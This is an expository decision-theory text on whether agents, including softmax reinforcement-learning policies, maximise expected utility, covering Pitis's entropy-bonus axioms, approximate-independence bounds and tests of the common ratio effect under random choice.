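If π is optimal, U(π) is at least as large as every U(d). An average with positive weights can equal the largest of its terms only if all the terms are equal. So π is exactly optimal only if all deterministic policies are equally good.

In a deterministic environment, each reachable trajectory is the certain result of some deterministic policy, so all reachable trajectories must have the same utility. In a random environment, their utilities can differ. Suppose the robot always takes the short road and its only decision is at the tree, where it tosses a coin to choose between waiting and turning back. The crew clears the road half the time, so the robot is an exact maximiser if u is 1 for waiting until the road clears, 0 for waiting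 in vain and 0.5 for turning back. If the crew becomes slightly more reliable, the coin toss no longer maximises expected utility under this u. The coin toss is optimal at both levels of reliability only if u is the same for all three trajectories that involve the tree.

(What counts as randomising depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. Computer programs usually take their random numbers from a deterministic generator. If the generator's starting number is part of the history, the policy is deterministic and the indicator construction applies again.)

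The most common random policy in AI research is softmax, or Boltzmann, choice. It follows Luce's rule, choosing action a in state s with probability proportional to the action's strength, exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the value of taking a and carrying on from there, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. Every action has a positive probability, so by the proof above a softmax agent exactly maximises a utility function only if the function ranks all policies equally.

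A softmax agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), can come close to maximising expected utility. With two actions whose values differ by δ, its expected loss is δ/(1 + exp(βδ)), which never exceeds 0.28/β. If values run from 0 to 1 and β = 10, that is less than 0.03. For whole runs, *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a bound of ln n/(β(1 − γ)), where n is the number of actions and γ < 1 is the largest per-step discount factor, and proves that the expected return never falls as β rises. A softmax agent with a large β is therefore a near-maximiser if we treat its entire policy as one option, though it can still occasionally choose a bad action.

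### Pitis's separation of chance and choice

Silviu Pitis does not regard softmax as a defective form of maximising. He asks which axioms would make it exactly right.

Many training methods reward an agent for being random as well as for doing well. The value of a state is then

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s)Q(s, a) + H(π)/β,

where H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice. Entropy is 0 if one action is certain and ln n if n actions are equally likely. Suppose two actions are each worth 0.5 and β = 10. A state in which the agent picks between them at random is worth 0.5 + 0.069 = 0.569. If nature tosses a fair coin between the same two continuations, the result is worth 0.5. Yet the two situations give the agent the same probabilities of the same trajectories. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms they are one lottery, and it has two values.

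Pitis responds by restricting the lotteries to which independence applies. He defines a base prospect as a starting state paired with a deterministic plan, so all its randomness comes from the environment. His axioms are as follows.

1. **Expected utility for chance.** The agent's preferences over lotteries among base prospects, where nature draws the plan before it begins, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
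2. **Dynamic consistency.** If two plans begin with the same action, the agent ranks them as it ranks what follows that action.
3. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** (a) The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values. (b) The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Pitis calls part (b) Value IIA.
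4. **Monotonicity.** (a) Better actions are more likely. (b) Improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

By an earlier theorem of his, axioms 1 and 2 imply that a plan's value is the reward for its first action plus a multiple of the expected value of the rest. He assumes this still holds when the agent will choose at random in the next state. If there are at least three actions and future values are multiplied by less than 1 at each step, axioms 3 and 4 then hold exactly when, for some β > 0, the agent uses softmax and values each state with the entropy bonus.

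The softmax part follows from 3(a) by an argument that goes back to Luce. Let ψ(d) be the odds of one action over another when their Q-values differ by d. The odds of a over b times the odds of b over c equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd).

The bonus comes from 3(b). Together with monotonicity, it implies that removing an action of probability p always costs the same amount f(p), whatever else is on the menu. Now build up a menu of three actions one at a time. The final value can't depend on the order, and this gives an equation for f. Combined with the softmax odds for menus of two, it leaves one solution,

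f(p) = −ln(1 − p)/β.

Adding up these contributions across a menu gives V = ln(Σₐ exp(βQₐ))/β, which for a softmax agent is the average Q-value plus H(π)/β. With β = 1 and every action worth 0, a menu of one action has value 0, a menu of two has value ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and a menu of three has value ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The argument depends mostly on Value IIA, as Pitis says himself. He argues that, under 3(a), removing any action of probability p multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/(1 − p), and that two removals that affect choice in the same way should also affect value in the same way. It is hard to see why, since how an agent redistributes its probabilities after losing an action need not reflect how much value it lost.

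Under Value IIA, adding a second button that does the same thing as the first raises the value of the menu by ln 2/β, and the value keeps growing as more are added. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst is worth 0 and β = 10, then a menu of about 22,000 buttons that all lead to the worst outcome is worth as much as getting the best outcome for certain. An agent that averages Q-values over its own random choices gives the extra buttons no value. It violates Value IIA, because removing one of several equally valuable actions doesn't change the menu's value, however likely the agent was to choose that action.

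Pitis acknowledges the related problem for choice probabilities. If a language model picks among eleven equally good replies, ten of which paraphrase each other, softmax gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability. He recommends grouping similar actions to avoid this. He also shows that, given the rest of his axioms, two other assumptions could replace Value IIA. One is that a tiny improvement in an action raises the menu's value in proportion to that action's probability. These replacements lead to the same result, so the example of the 22,000 buttons still applies.

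The deeper premise is that choosing is worth more to an agent than having nature choose with the same odds. Pitis assumes this rather than deriving it, on the grounds that an agent that chooses can still adapt. But a complete policy already specifies how the agent adapts to everything it might observe, and the Q-values include the benefit of adapting, so the bonus is added on top of that benefit. The bonus makes sense for a designer who distrusts the agent's current estimates, but much less sense as a requirement on an agent with a settled view of its prospects.

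An observer also cannot use the theorem to infer axiom 1 from softmax behaviour. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and let the reward for action a after history h be ln π(a | h)/β. With the entropy bonus and no discounting, every state has value 0 under π, and any policy that behaves differently scores less. So every such policy exactly maximises expected reward plus the entropy bonus for some reward function, just as every deterministic policy exactly maximises some utility function.

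### What gives the axioms content

Watching one policy in one environment amounts to watching one choice from a menu of the lotteries that the available policies would produce. To test the independence axiom, the observer needs to see choices in which the same trajectories appear in different lotteries.

Suppose the delivery robot has to commit in the depot to waiting or turning back if it meets a fallen tree, because it will have no time to decide there. It commits to turning back when a tree has certainly fallen, but to waiting when the chance of a tree is 25%. The second pair of lotteries is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of "no tree, delivery". If both choices express strict preferences, they violate the independence axiom, and no utility function on the four trajectories fits them both, though one could easily fit either choice alone.

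However, if the robot learns the odds from a screen in the depot, and the screen's reading is part of the trajectory, then "the screen showed 25%, tree, wait, road clears" and "the screen showed 100%, tree, wait, road clears" are different outcomes. The two menus then no longer share any trajectories, and the indicator construction works again. New lotteries therefore test the axioms only if we also limit which differences between trajectories make them different outcomes.

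Philosophers and economists encountered this problem long before anyone applied it to machines. The economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding the second apple reverses his choice between an apple and nothing. His choices make sense because taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so taking an apple is a different option in each case.

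The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences are no longer cyclical if staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering count as different outcomes. He ranks the first of these highest, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and the second. But no menu can offer Maurice a choice between the two ways of staying at home, so the axioms apply to a comparison that no behaviour could reveal. Anyone with cyclical preferences could use the same defence.

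Broome proposes treating outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the day of the week on which Maurice was asked probably isn't. This restores the content of the axioms, but it requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about, which the axioms were not supposed to require. An observer who can't make that judgement can still list the outcomes before looking at the choices and report any violation relative to that list.

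Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, let an outcome include what the agent chose, what it received and what it would have received from the other options. Maximising expected utility on this larger space of outcomes satisfies all four axioms. The same agent's choices can violate the axioms if an observer describes outcomes only by the money the agent receives.

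One of their examples is a formula for regret from the economist David Bell. An agent that receives y, when the other option would have paid z, gets a utility of

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)).

The agent dislikes falling behind more than it likes getting ahead, and its dislike grows more than proportionally with the gap. Suppose that λ = 0.003 and the lotteries pay out independently. In the common ratio problem, an agent that picks A, the 80% chance of 4,000, has a 20% chance of ending up 3,000 behind. With B, the certain 3,000, it can never be more than 1,000 behind, so it picks B. In the other menu, picking C, the 20% chance of 4,000, again gives it a 20% chance of ending up 3,000 behind. Picking D, the 25% chance of 3,000, gives it a 15% chance of ending up 4,000 behind. Under this formula, a gap of 4,000 is far worse than one of 3,000, so it picks C. These choices violate independence for money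 prizes but satisfy it on the larger space.

This consistency depends on outcomes that nobody can fully observe. Nobody can observe what the rejected lottery would have paid unless someone also plays it out, and the calculation above needed an assumption about how the two lotteries are related. Koch and colleagues note that the expected value of such a utility function generally depends on the joint distribution of the actual and hypothetical results, which cannot be determined from data on realised outcomes alone.

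### From trajectories to rewards

One can also keep all the trajectories, rather than merging outcomes, and constrain how their utilities relate to one another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one of three axioms, each stronger than the last, to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

| Additional axiom | What it requires | Resulting utility |
|---|---|---|
| Memorylessness | A shared past never affects the ranking of two futures from the same state | r(t) + m(t)u(τ) for a step t followed by τ |
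| Additivity | The same, even if the shared past occurs in only one branch of a larger lottery | r(t) + u(τ) |
| Path-obliviousness | Only the states in which a trajectory starts and ends matter | φ(end) − φ(start) |

A memoryless agent ranks lotteries over what comes next in the same way whether or not a step t has just happened. Two expected utility functions that give the same ranking differ only in their zero and unit, so the utility of t followed by a trajectory τ must be r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) positive. The number r(t) is a reward for the step, and m(t) scales everything that comes later. If each delivery counts half as much to a robot once it has broken a parcel, then m = 0.5 for the step in which the parcel breaks.

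Additivity forces m to be 1. Let τ be a trajectory that is better or worse than stopping at once. A fair coin toss between τ and stopping is obviously as good as a fair coin toss between stopping and τ. Additivity allows us to put t in front of the first branch on each side, which leaves

½(t, then τ) + ½(stop) ~ ½(t, then stop) + ½τ.

If stopping has utility 0, this means r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ), so m(t) = 1. The utility of a trajectory is then the sum of its rewards, as in standard reinforcement learning.

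These axioms greatly restrict the utility function. In a deterministic world with 10 states and 4 actions, about a trillion trajectories of 20 steps begin in any given state, and without further axioms each can have its own utility. Additivity leaves only 40 rewards to choose, one for each action in each state. Some policies now conflict with the theory. A robot that turns left at a crossroads when it came from the north and right when it came from the south can satisfy memorylessness only if the two futures are equally good.

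Even with additive rewards, any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state can be described as maximising expected utility, because the rewards of 0 and −1 from the start of this section are additive. The same freedom in choosing rewards is a problem for methods that infer rewards from behaviour. Path-obliviousness generally rules out the 0 and −1 rewards, because it lets an action matter only through the state it leads to. That assumption suits chess, where only the final position counts, but not figure skating, where the whole performance does.

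When preferences depend on the past, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state. In the thousand-year book example, the state would need to record whether someone has read the book in every year so far. Each addition makes the axioms easier to satisfy. Once the state contains the full history, every trajectory ends in a different state, and φ can take any value there. Even path-obliviousness then allows the indicator function.

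## If an agent nearly maximises expected utility, how nearly does it obey the axioms?

A near-maximiser is an agent that always picks an option whose expected utility is within a tolerance ε of the best available, on a scale where the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has 0. With ε = 0.05, the loss from any choice is at most equivalent to a drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. For any ε above zero, such an agent can still violate transitivity and independence, but the tolerance limits how much utility is at stake in each violation. If the agent's preferences form an exact ranking, this limit takes a simple form that shows how nearly the agent satisfies independence.

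### Cycles

Suppose three options x, y and z have expected utilities of 0, 0.6ε and 1.2ε. The agent may pick x over y and y over z, because each choice loses it only 0.6ε. But it must pick z over x, since picking x would lose it 1.2ε. If we read these choices as strict preferences, they form a cycle.

An agent that loses at most ε on each choice can also lose much more than ε over a sequence of choices. Suppose ε = 0.05 and there are 21 lotteries with expected utilities of 1, 0.95, 0.90 and so on down to 0. An agent that starts with the best lottery may swap it for the second best, swap that for the third best, and end up with the worst after twenty swaps, each within its tolerance. This cannot happen if the tolerance applies to the agent's whole policy, because accepting every swap gives an expected utility 1 lower than refusing them all.

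Luce's *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956) gave axioms for agents that cannot tell close options apart. In the simplest case, the agent strictly prefers p to q exactly when U(p) > U(q) + ε, and is otherwise indifferent. It can then be indifferent between x and y and between y and z, but prefer z to x, so its indifference is not transitive. Its strict preference is still transitive, because if U(p) exceeds U(q) by more than ε, and U(q) exceeds U(r) by more than ε, then U(p) exceeds U(r) by more than 2ε. Luce showed that preferences with this structure, called semiorders, are essentially equivalent to a utility function with a just noticeable difference, which may vary along the scale.

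*Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation* (2018) extends the idea to lotteries by giving axioms that characterise expected utility with a threshold. Peter Fishburn had listed this counterpart of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as an open problem in 1968. The result also gives an interpretation of epsilon equilibrium, in which no player in a game could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

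The choices that a near-maximiser *must* make between pairs of options follow a semiorder. When two options are within ε of each other in expected utility, it need not be indifferent and could pick the worse one every time. Random mistakes can also produce cycles, but a near-maximiser may repeat the same cycle every time.

Even strict preferences can cycle if the agent applies a threshold to several aspects of its options separately. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) discusses this case, building on a result by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. For example, suppose a delivery robot scores three routes for speed, safety and cheapness, ignores any difference of a single point, and adds up the rest:

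| Route | Speed | Safety | Cheapness |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The robot prefers North to Middle because it is two points faster, Middle to South because it is two points safer, and South to North because it is two points cheaper. All three routes have a total score of 3, so the robot loses nothing by any of these choices, but its strict preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

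### Reversals of independence

Suppose p has a higher expected utility than q by a gap g that is larger than ε, so the agent must choose p. If we mix each of them with the same third lottery r, with probability α of getting p or q, the gap between the mixtures is αg. When α is below ε/g, this gap is less than ε, so the agent may choose the mixture that contains q.

In the common ratio problem, suppose the utilities of 0, 3,000 and 4,000 are 0, 0.9 and 1. The expected utility of B (3,000 for certain) is then 0.1 higher than that of A (an 80% chance of 4,000), but the expected utility of D (a 25% chance of 3,000) is only 0.025 higher than that of C (a 20% chance of 4,000). An agent with a tolerance of 0.03 must therefore choose B over A but may choose C over D. The same pattern can occur at any positive tolerance ε up to 0.05, however small, if the utility of 3,000 is between 0.8 + ε and 0.8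 + 4ε.

For policies, a small mixing weight α corresponds to a rare event. Suppose the delivery robot gets a utility of 1 for delivering in time and 0 otherwise. At a fallen tree, waiting then has an expected utility of 0.5 and turning back has 0. If a tree falls on 2% of days, always turning back when it does lowers expected utility by just 0.01. In general, a policy that loses at most ε overall can do anything in situations that arise with a probability of ε or less. An observer who knows only that the policy is nearly optimal therefore cannot infer how the agent behaves in those situations.

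If a near-maximiser chooses p over q, but chooses the mixture with q over the mixture with p, then U(p) − U(q) must be between −ε and ε/α. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.25, the difference is between −0.01 and 0.04, so common ratio reversals can occur only between lotteries that are close in value.

An agent that nearly maximises expected utility may also lack the exact break-even probabilities that the theorem uses to define utility. When the agent chooses between an outcome c and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability t and the worst otherwise, it must choose the lottery if t is above u(c) + ε, and c if t is below u(c) − ε. In between, it may choose either, and even switch back and forth as t rises. Choices of this kind can only locate u(c) within a band 2ε wide.

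### Approximate versions of independence

Chambers and Echenique start from the axioms and ask, if an agent almost satisfies independence, how close it must be to expected utility. Similar questions arise elsewhere in the theory of choice. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) studies an approximate version of John Harsanyi's theorem on combining individual utilities into a social one, and mentions Elchanan Mossel's quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting.

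Chambers and Echenique assume that the agent's preferences are exactly complete, transitive and continuous. For their main result they also assume that the best and worst lotteries are single outcomes, b and w, and that a higher chance of b instead of w is always better. Each lottery p is then exactly as good as one mixture of b and w. The score of p, written s(p), is the probability of b in that mixture.

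Under exact independence, the score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts. Chambers and Echenique let it be off by a small amount. Their axiom, *ε-reduction of compound lotteries*, requires that for any p and q and any λ between 0 and 1,

|s(λp + (1 − λ)q) − [λs(p) + (1 − λ)s(q)]| < ε.

The axiom limits how much the value of λp + (1 − λ)q changes when we replace p and q by equally good mixtures of b and w. Despite its name, it doesn't test whether the agent can multiply probabilities, because λp + (1 − λ)q is a single lottery with the probabilities already worked out. An experimenter can check one instance by finding three break-even probabilities. ε limits the violation over all lotteries, unlike the indices of inconsistency that economists compute from recorded choices.

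The rank-dependent agent from earlier, which distorts probabilities before averaging, can satisfy ε-reduction only if ε is larger than 0.074. It is indifferent between 3,000 for certain and a 93.7% chance of 4,000, so 3,000 has a score of 0.937. A 70% chance of 3,000 should then score 0.7 × 0.937 = 0.656. But the agent finds it only as good as a 58.2% chance of 4,000, which scores 0.582, or 0.074 less.

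We can define an expected utility function by averaging the scores of the outcomes, U(p) = Σ p(c)s(c). Chambers and Echenique prove that if there are d + 1 outcomes and ε-reduction holds, s(p) and U(p) differ by less than dε for every lottery p. If p has only k possible outcomes, they differ by less than (k − 1)ε, and if p gives one outcome for sure, they are equal.

The proof adds one outcome at a time. For a lottery with two possible outcomes, the claim is the axiom itself. A lottery with three can be treated as a mixture of the first outcome and a lottery over the other two. The lottery over the other two has an error of less than ε, and the mixing adds less than ε, so the total is below 2ε. Each further outcome adds at most another ε.

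The result depends on fixing the scale, because an increasing transformation of s would keep the preferences but could change the distance between s and U. Here, both functions run from 0 to 1 and agree on every certain outcome, and a distance of 0.05 corresponds to a difference of 5 percentage points in the chance of getting b instead of w.

### A version that is stricter than it looks

Chambers and Echenique also relax independence more directly. *ε-independence* requires that if p ~ q, then for any lottery r and any α there is some α′ within ε of α such that

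αp + (1 − α)r ~ α′q + (1 − α′)r.

In other words, a small change in the mixing probability is enough to restore the indifference. From this axiom they derive a distance of less than (d + 1)²ε between the agent's utility function and an expected utility function. (The proof again uses the assumption that a higher chance of the best outcome is always better.)

They motivate the approach with the rank-dependent agent's choice of C over D. If we raise the chance of winning in D from 25% to 27%, the agent prefers D to C, as we would expect from its preference for B over A. Changing the mixing probability by 0.02 therefore removes the violation. Chambers and Echenique point out that this applies only to the lotteries in the example.

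Over all lotteries, this agent does not satisfy ε-independence for any ε. Let r be q. The right-hand side is then q whatever α′ is, so the axiom requires the agent to be *exactly* indifferent between q and every mixture of p and q. But the rank-dependent agent values a fair coin toss between two equally good lotteries less than either one. If 3,000 for certain and a 93.7% chance of 4,000 each have a value of 1, the coin toss between them has a value of 0.985.

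Chambers and Echenique leave open whether being close to expected utility implies some degree of ε-independence. The same case shows that it doesn't, at least for the axiom as they state it. An agent that distorts probabilities much less can be as close to expected utility as we like and still break the exact indifference. ε-reduction is a better measure of how nearly an agent satisfies independence, because being close to expected utility does imply some degree of ε-reduction.

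### From near-maximising to approximate independence

Suppose a function V represents the agent's preferences and is within ε of an expected utility function U for every lottery. Both functions range from 0 to 1, and they agree on any outcome that is certain to happen. Chambers and Echenique prove that the agent then satisfies 4ε-reduction.

1. By the definition of the score, p is as good as the mixture of b and w that gives b with probability s(p). V assigns the same number to both, and U assigns s(p) to the mixture. Moving from U(p) to V(p) changes the number by less than ε, and moving from V to U for the mixture changes it by less than ε again. So |U(p) − s(p)| < 2ε.
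2. The same holds for q. Since U averages exactly, U(λp + (1 − λ)q) is within 2ε of λs(p) + (1 − λ)s(q).
3. Step 1 also applies to the lottery λp + (1 − λ)q, so its score is within 2ε of its expected utility.
4. Adding the errors from steps 2 and 3 puts the score of the mixture within 4ε of the average score.

We can get a tighter bound by starting from the near-maximiser's choices. Suppose its preferences form an exact, continuous ranking, and it never picks an option whose expected utility is more than ε below the best. It is indifferent between p and the mixture that gives b with probability s(p), so it might pick either. Their expected utilities therefore differ by at most ε, so |U(p) − s(p)| ≤ ε. Steps 2 to 4 then give a total error of at most 2ε instead of 4ε.

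So for an agent with an exact ranking, a tolerance of 0.01 means that a mixture's score is always within 0.02 of the weighted average of its parts' scores, however many outcomes there are. In the common ratio problem, D's score must therefore be within 0.02 of s(B)/4, where s(B) is B's score.

### The cost of using the nearby utility function

An observer who knows U may want to predict the agent's choices or choose on its behalf. Suppose s and U never differ by more than η. Let p be the option on a menu with the highest U, and q the option that the agent itself likes best. Then

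s(p) ≥ U(p) − η ≥ U(q) − η ≥ s(q) − 2η.

The first and last steps each lose at most η, and the middle step loses nothing because p maximises U. If the agent chooses by U, its choice is therefore at most 2η below the best option on its own scale. By the same argument with s and U exchanged, an agent that maximises s also maximises U to within 2η.

The actual loss is often much smaller. The rank-dependent agent scores C at 0.200 and D at 0.198, while their expected utilities are 0.200 and 0.234. Someone who maximises U on the agent's behalf chooses D. The agent would have preferred C, but the mistake lowers its score by only 0.002.

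Prediction is harder, because the observer can be sure of the agent's choice only if the best option leads the others by more than 2η in expected utility. With η = 0.05, the observer can use U to predict that the delivery robot will wait at the tree if waiting leads by 0.15, but can't be sure of any choice in which the lead is below 0.1. An observer whose utility function is close to the agent's own over all lotteries may therefore still mispredict every close decision.

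### Applying the bounds to trajectories

If an agent maximises expected utility to within some error, it satisfies independence to within twice that error, whatever the outcomes are. Chambers and Echenique's bounds for the converse, from approximate independence to near-maximising, grow with the number of outcomes. This growth matters little for money lotteries with three prizes, but a great deal when the outcomes are whole trajectories.

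Suppose an episode has ten steps with two possibilities at each. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 trajectories, so d = 1,023. To guarantee that the agent's utility function is within 0.05 of an expected utility function, the bound for ε-reduction requires

ε = 0.05/1,023 ≈ 0.00005,

and the bound for ε-independence requires

ε = 0.05/1,024² ≈ 0.00000005.

No experiment could establish either. However, these figures are calculated from upper bounds that Chambers and Echenique do not show to be tight, and both bounds are far too pessimistic.

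The proof for ε-reduction adds the outcomes one at a time, so errors can accumulate over 1,023 steps. Following the tree of possible events gives a smaller bound. The first step divides the trajectories into two groups of 512, so any lottery over them is a mixture of two lotteries, one for each group. The mixing adds an error of less than ε. The errors within the two groups are averaged, weighted by each group's probability, rather than added. The second step divides each group in two again, adding at most another ε, and after ten steps every group contains a single trajectory. The total error is below 10ε, so ε = 0.005 is enough to keep it below 0.05.

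For ε-independence, we can replace the two parts of a mixture with equally good mixtures of b and w, one part at a time. Each replacement changes the mixing probability by less than ε, so the agent satisfies 2ε-reduction, as long as b and w are single outcomes. The halving argument then gives 20ε.

| Axiom | Method of proof | Distance with 1,024 trajectories | ε needed for a distance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
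| ε-reduction | One outcome at a time | 1,023ε | 0.00005 |
| ε-reduction | Halving | 10ε | 0.005 |
| ε-independence | Chambers and Echenique's theorem | 1,048,576ε | 0.00000005 |
| ε-independence | Halving | 20ε | 0.0025 |

Bounds for almost convex functions improved in a similar way. Makó and Páles (2012) recount that D. H. Hyers and Stanisław Ulam first proved a bound that grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, and that later work by Green and Cholewa replaced it with one that grows only with the logarithm of that number. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts found the exact constants in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants in a Theorem of Hyers and Ulam*. Their result applies here because s − U and U − s are both almost convex in their sense and are zero at every certain outcome. For 1,024 outcomes their constant is exactly 10, the same as halving gives.

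A cleverer proof could not remove the dependence on the number of steps altogether. *The local stability of convexity, affinity and of the Jensen equation* proves that for almost convex functions the constant must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of dimensions. An example based on the entropy of lotteries shows that the same is true of scores. Measured in bits, entropy is 1 for a fair coin toss and 10 for a lottery with 1,024 equally likely outcomes.

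Suppose one trajectory is worth 1, one is worth 0 and the other 1,022 are each worth 0.5. The agent values any lottery over these 1,022 at 0.5 plus ε times its entropy in bits. If the lottery can also end in the best or worst trajectory, the agent multiplies the entropy term by the probability of ending in neither. Mixing two lotteries produces an entropy at most one bit above the average of theirs, since one bit is enough to record which lottery was drawn. So the agent never violates reduction by more than ε. But it values an even chance of all 1,022 trajectories at almost 10ε more than any one of them.

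The distance can therefore grow with the length of the episode. For 100 binary steps, the halving bound is 100ε, so guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.05 requires ε to be at most 0.0005. That is demanding, but far less so than the number of trajectories, about 10³⁰, would suggest. It is also hard to test, because for just one lottery over all 1,024 trajectories of the ten-step episode, an experimenter would have to check 1,023 mixtures, one for each point where the tree branches.

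### What the tolerance leaves out

All these numbers depend on the best and worst outcomes on the list. Suppose we add losing one's home to the prizes in the common ratio problem, and give it a utility of 0 and 4,000 a utility of 1. Winning nothing might then have a utility of 0.99. All four lotteries would have expected utilities between 0.99 and 1, so a tolerance of 0.01 would allow any pattern of choices between them. Lists of trajectories often include a disaster, so even an agent that makes its everyday decisions by tossing a coin may count as a near-maximiser. A tolerance is informative only if it is small compared with the differences in utility between the options the agent actually faces.

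The theorems also assume that completeness, transitivity and continuity hold exactly, so they do not cover the agent that cycles through x, y and z. This is a strong assumption. Jamison and Lau (1973) note in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* that an exact ranking implies virtually perfect powers of discrimination, which a near-maximiser may lack.

An experimenter could easily miss a cycle in the agent's choices. Suppose she measures each lottery's score by comparing it with a mixture of the best and worst outcomes, raising the chance of the best from 0 until the agent first prefers the mixture to the lottery. For a near-maximiser, this score is within ε of the lottery's expected utility, whether or not the agent's choices cycle. Three such scores will therefore satisfy the reduction condition to within 2ε, just as they would for an agent with an exact ranking. To find the cycle, she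 has to offer the agent x against y, y against z, and z against x.

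## How can random choice be told apart from a violation of independence?

An agent whose answers to the same question vary will sometimes choose B, the certain 3,000, from one menu and C, the 20% chance of 4,000, from the other, even if its underlying preferences satisfy independence. To detect a violation, an observer needs to know how often the agent makes each choice and have some idea of what makes its choices vary. Under the common models of noise, dividing the winning probabilities by four may change how often an expected utility maximiser picks the safer lottery, but not which lottery it picks more than half the time. So if one agent, asked many times, usually picks the safer lottery from one menu and the riskier lottery from the other, that is good evidence of a violation.

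People often choose differently when they face the same pair of lotteries again. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common ratio and common consequence effects arise from true preferences*, had 115 students in Zurich make each lottery choice 11 times. On the 12 choices that tested independence, participants gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every participant switched at least once.

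### Three models of random choice

The first model, *independent noise*, adds a separate random term to each lottery's expected utility every time the agent chooses. With a standard distribution for these terms, choices between p and q follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as in softmax, and the log-odds of choosing p are β[U(p) − U(q)], where β is the precision. Suppose β = 10 and the utilities of 0, 3,000 and 4,000 are 0, 0.9 and 1. Between 3,000 for certain and a 70% chance of 4,000, the certain option has the higher expected utility by 0.2, so the agent picks it 88% of the time. Dividing both winning probabilities by four shrinks this gap to 0.05, and the agent then picks the chance of 3,000 only 62% of the time.

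*Random expected utility*, the model that Gul and Pesendorfer axiomatised in 2006, draws a whole utility function at random and then maximises its expected value. Suppose that u(3,000) is 0.9 on 88% of occasions and 0.6 on the others. The agent takes the certain option whenever u(3,000) exceeds 0.7. It takes the safer lottery from the second menu whenever 0.25u(3,000) exceeds 0.175, which is the same condition, so it picks the safer option 88% of the time from both menus. Gul and Pesendorfer's main axiom, *linearity*, requires this for every mixture:

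Pr(p over q) = Pr(ap + (1 − a)r over aq + (1 − a)r).

This is the strict version of independence for choice frequencies.

In the third model, the agent has one fixed utility function but picks the worse option at a *constant error rate*, however large the difference between the options. With an error rate of 12%, it also picks the safer option 88% of the time from each menu.

| | Independent noise | Random expected utility | Constant error rate |
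|---|---|---|---|
| Safer option, first menu | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Safer option, second menu | 62% | 88% | 88% |
| Safer option first, riskier second | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Riskier option first, safer second | 7% | 11% | 11% |
| Independence holds in each draw | Never | Always | Yes, apart from slips |
| Chooses a dominated lottery | Often, if the difference is small | Never | At the error rate |

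The rows for pairs of choices assume that the agent draws a new utility function, or risks a new slip, for each menu. If a random expected utility agent uses the same utility function for both menus, it never produces either of the two conflicting patterns.

A lottery dominates another if, for every sum of money, it gives at least as high a chance of winning that sum or more, and a higher chance for at least one sum. A 25% chance of 3,000 dominates a 24% chance of 3,000. Their expected utilities differ by only 0.009, so the agent with independent noise picks the worse one 48% of the time. A random expected utility agent never picks the worse one, provided that every utility function it might draw assigns higher utility to more money. Dominated options can therefore distinguish random expected utility from a constant error rate, which the common ratio problem cannot do.

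Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid, in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox*, object to adding independent noise to each lottery's utility because the resulting utilities almost never satisfy the independence axiom. The axiom would require the random term on each mixture to equal the average of the terms on its parts, which has probability zero if the terms are independent and continuously distributed. They regard random expected utility as the better extension of the theory. Their objection is good if the random terms are part of what the agent wants at that moment. If the terms are slips in reading or calculating, we have no reason to expect them to obey an axiom about preferences.

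### The weak test and the strong test

Echenique and Tserenjigmid distinguish two tests of independence in the common ratio problem. Under the *weak test*, independence requires equal choice frequencies in both menus. The *strong test* requires only the same majority choice in both, so rejecting independence takes stronger evidence.

The agent with independent noise fails the weak test but passes the strong test. It chooses the better option 88% of the time with the original lotteries and 62% of the time after the winning probabilities are divided by four. The division shrinks the gap in expected utility but doesn't change its sign, so the better option is still chosen more than half the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that expected utility passes the strong test under a wide range of noise models, including many with correlated errors and some in which the agent misperceives the probabilities.

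Independent noise biases the weak test in a direction that depends on which option the agent prefers. If the agent prefers the certain option, the rate at which it picks the safer option falls towards 50% in the second menu. This looks like the common ratio effect, the pattern of choosing B and then C. If the agent prefers the risky option, that rate rises towards 50%, which looks like the reverse effect. In the example above, if u(3,000) is 0.5, the agent picks the safer option 12% of the time from the first menu and 38% from the second. The economist Graham Loomes raised this problem in 2005.

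Comparing the two conflicting patterns, as many experimenters do, is equivalent to the weak test and has the same bias. In the table, the agent with independent noise chooses the safer option and then the riskier one in 33% of pairs, and the opposite in 7%. The difference of 26 percentage points equals the difference between the frequencies with which it chooses the safer option, 88% and 62%. The two differences are always equal, because pairs in which the agent chooses consistently add equally to both frequencies.

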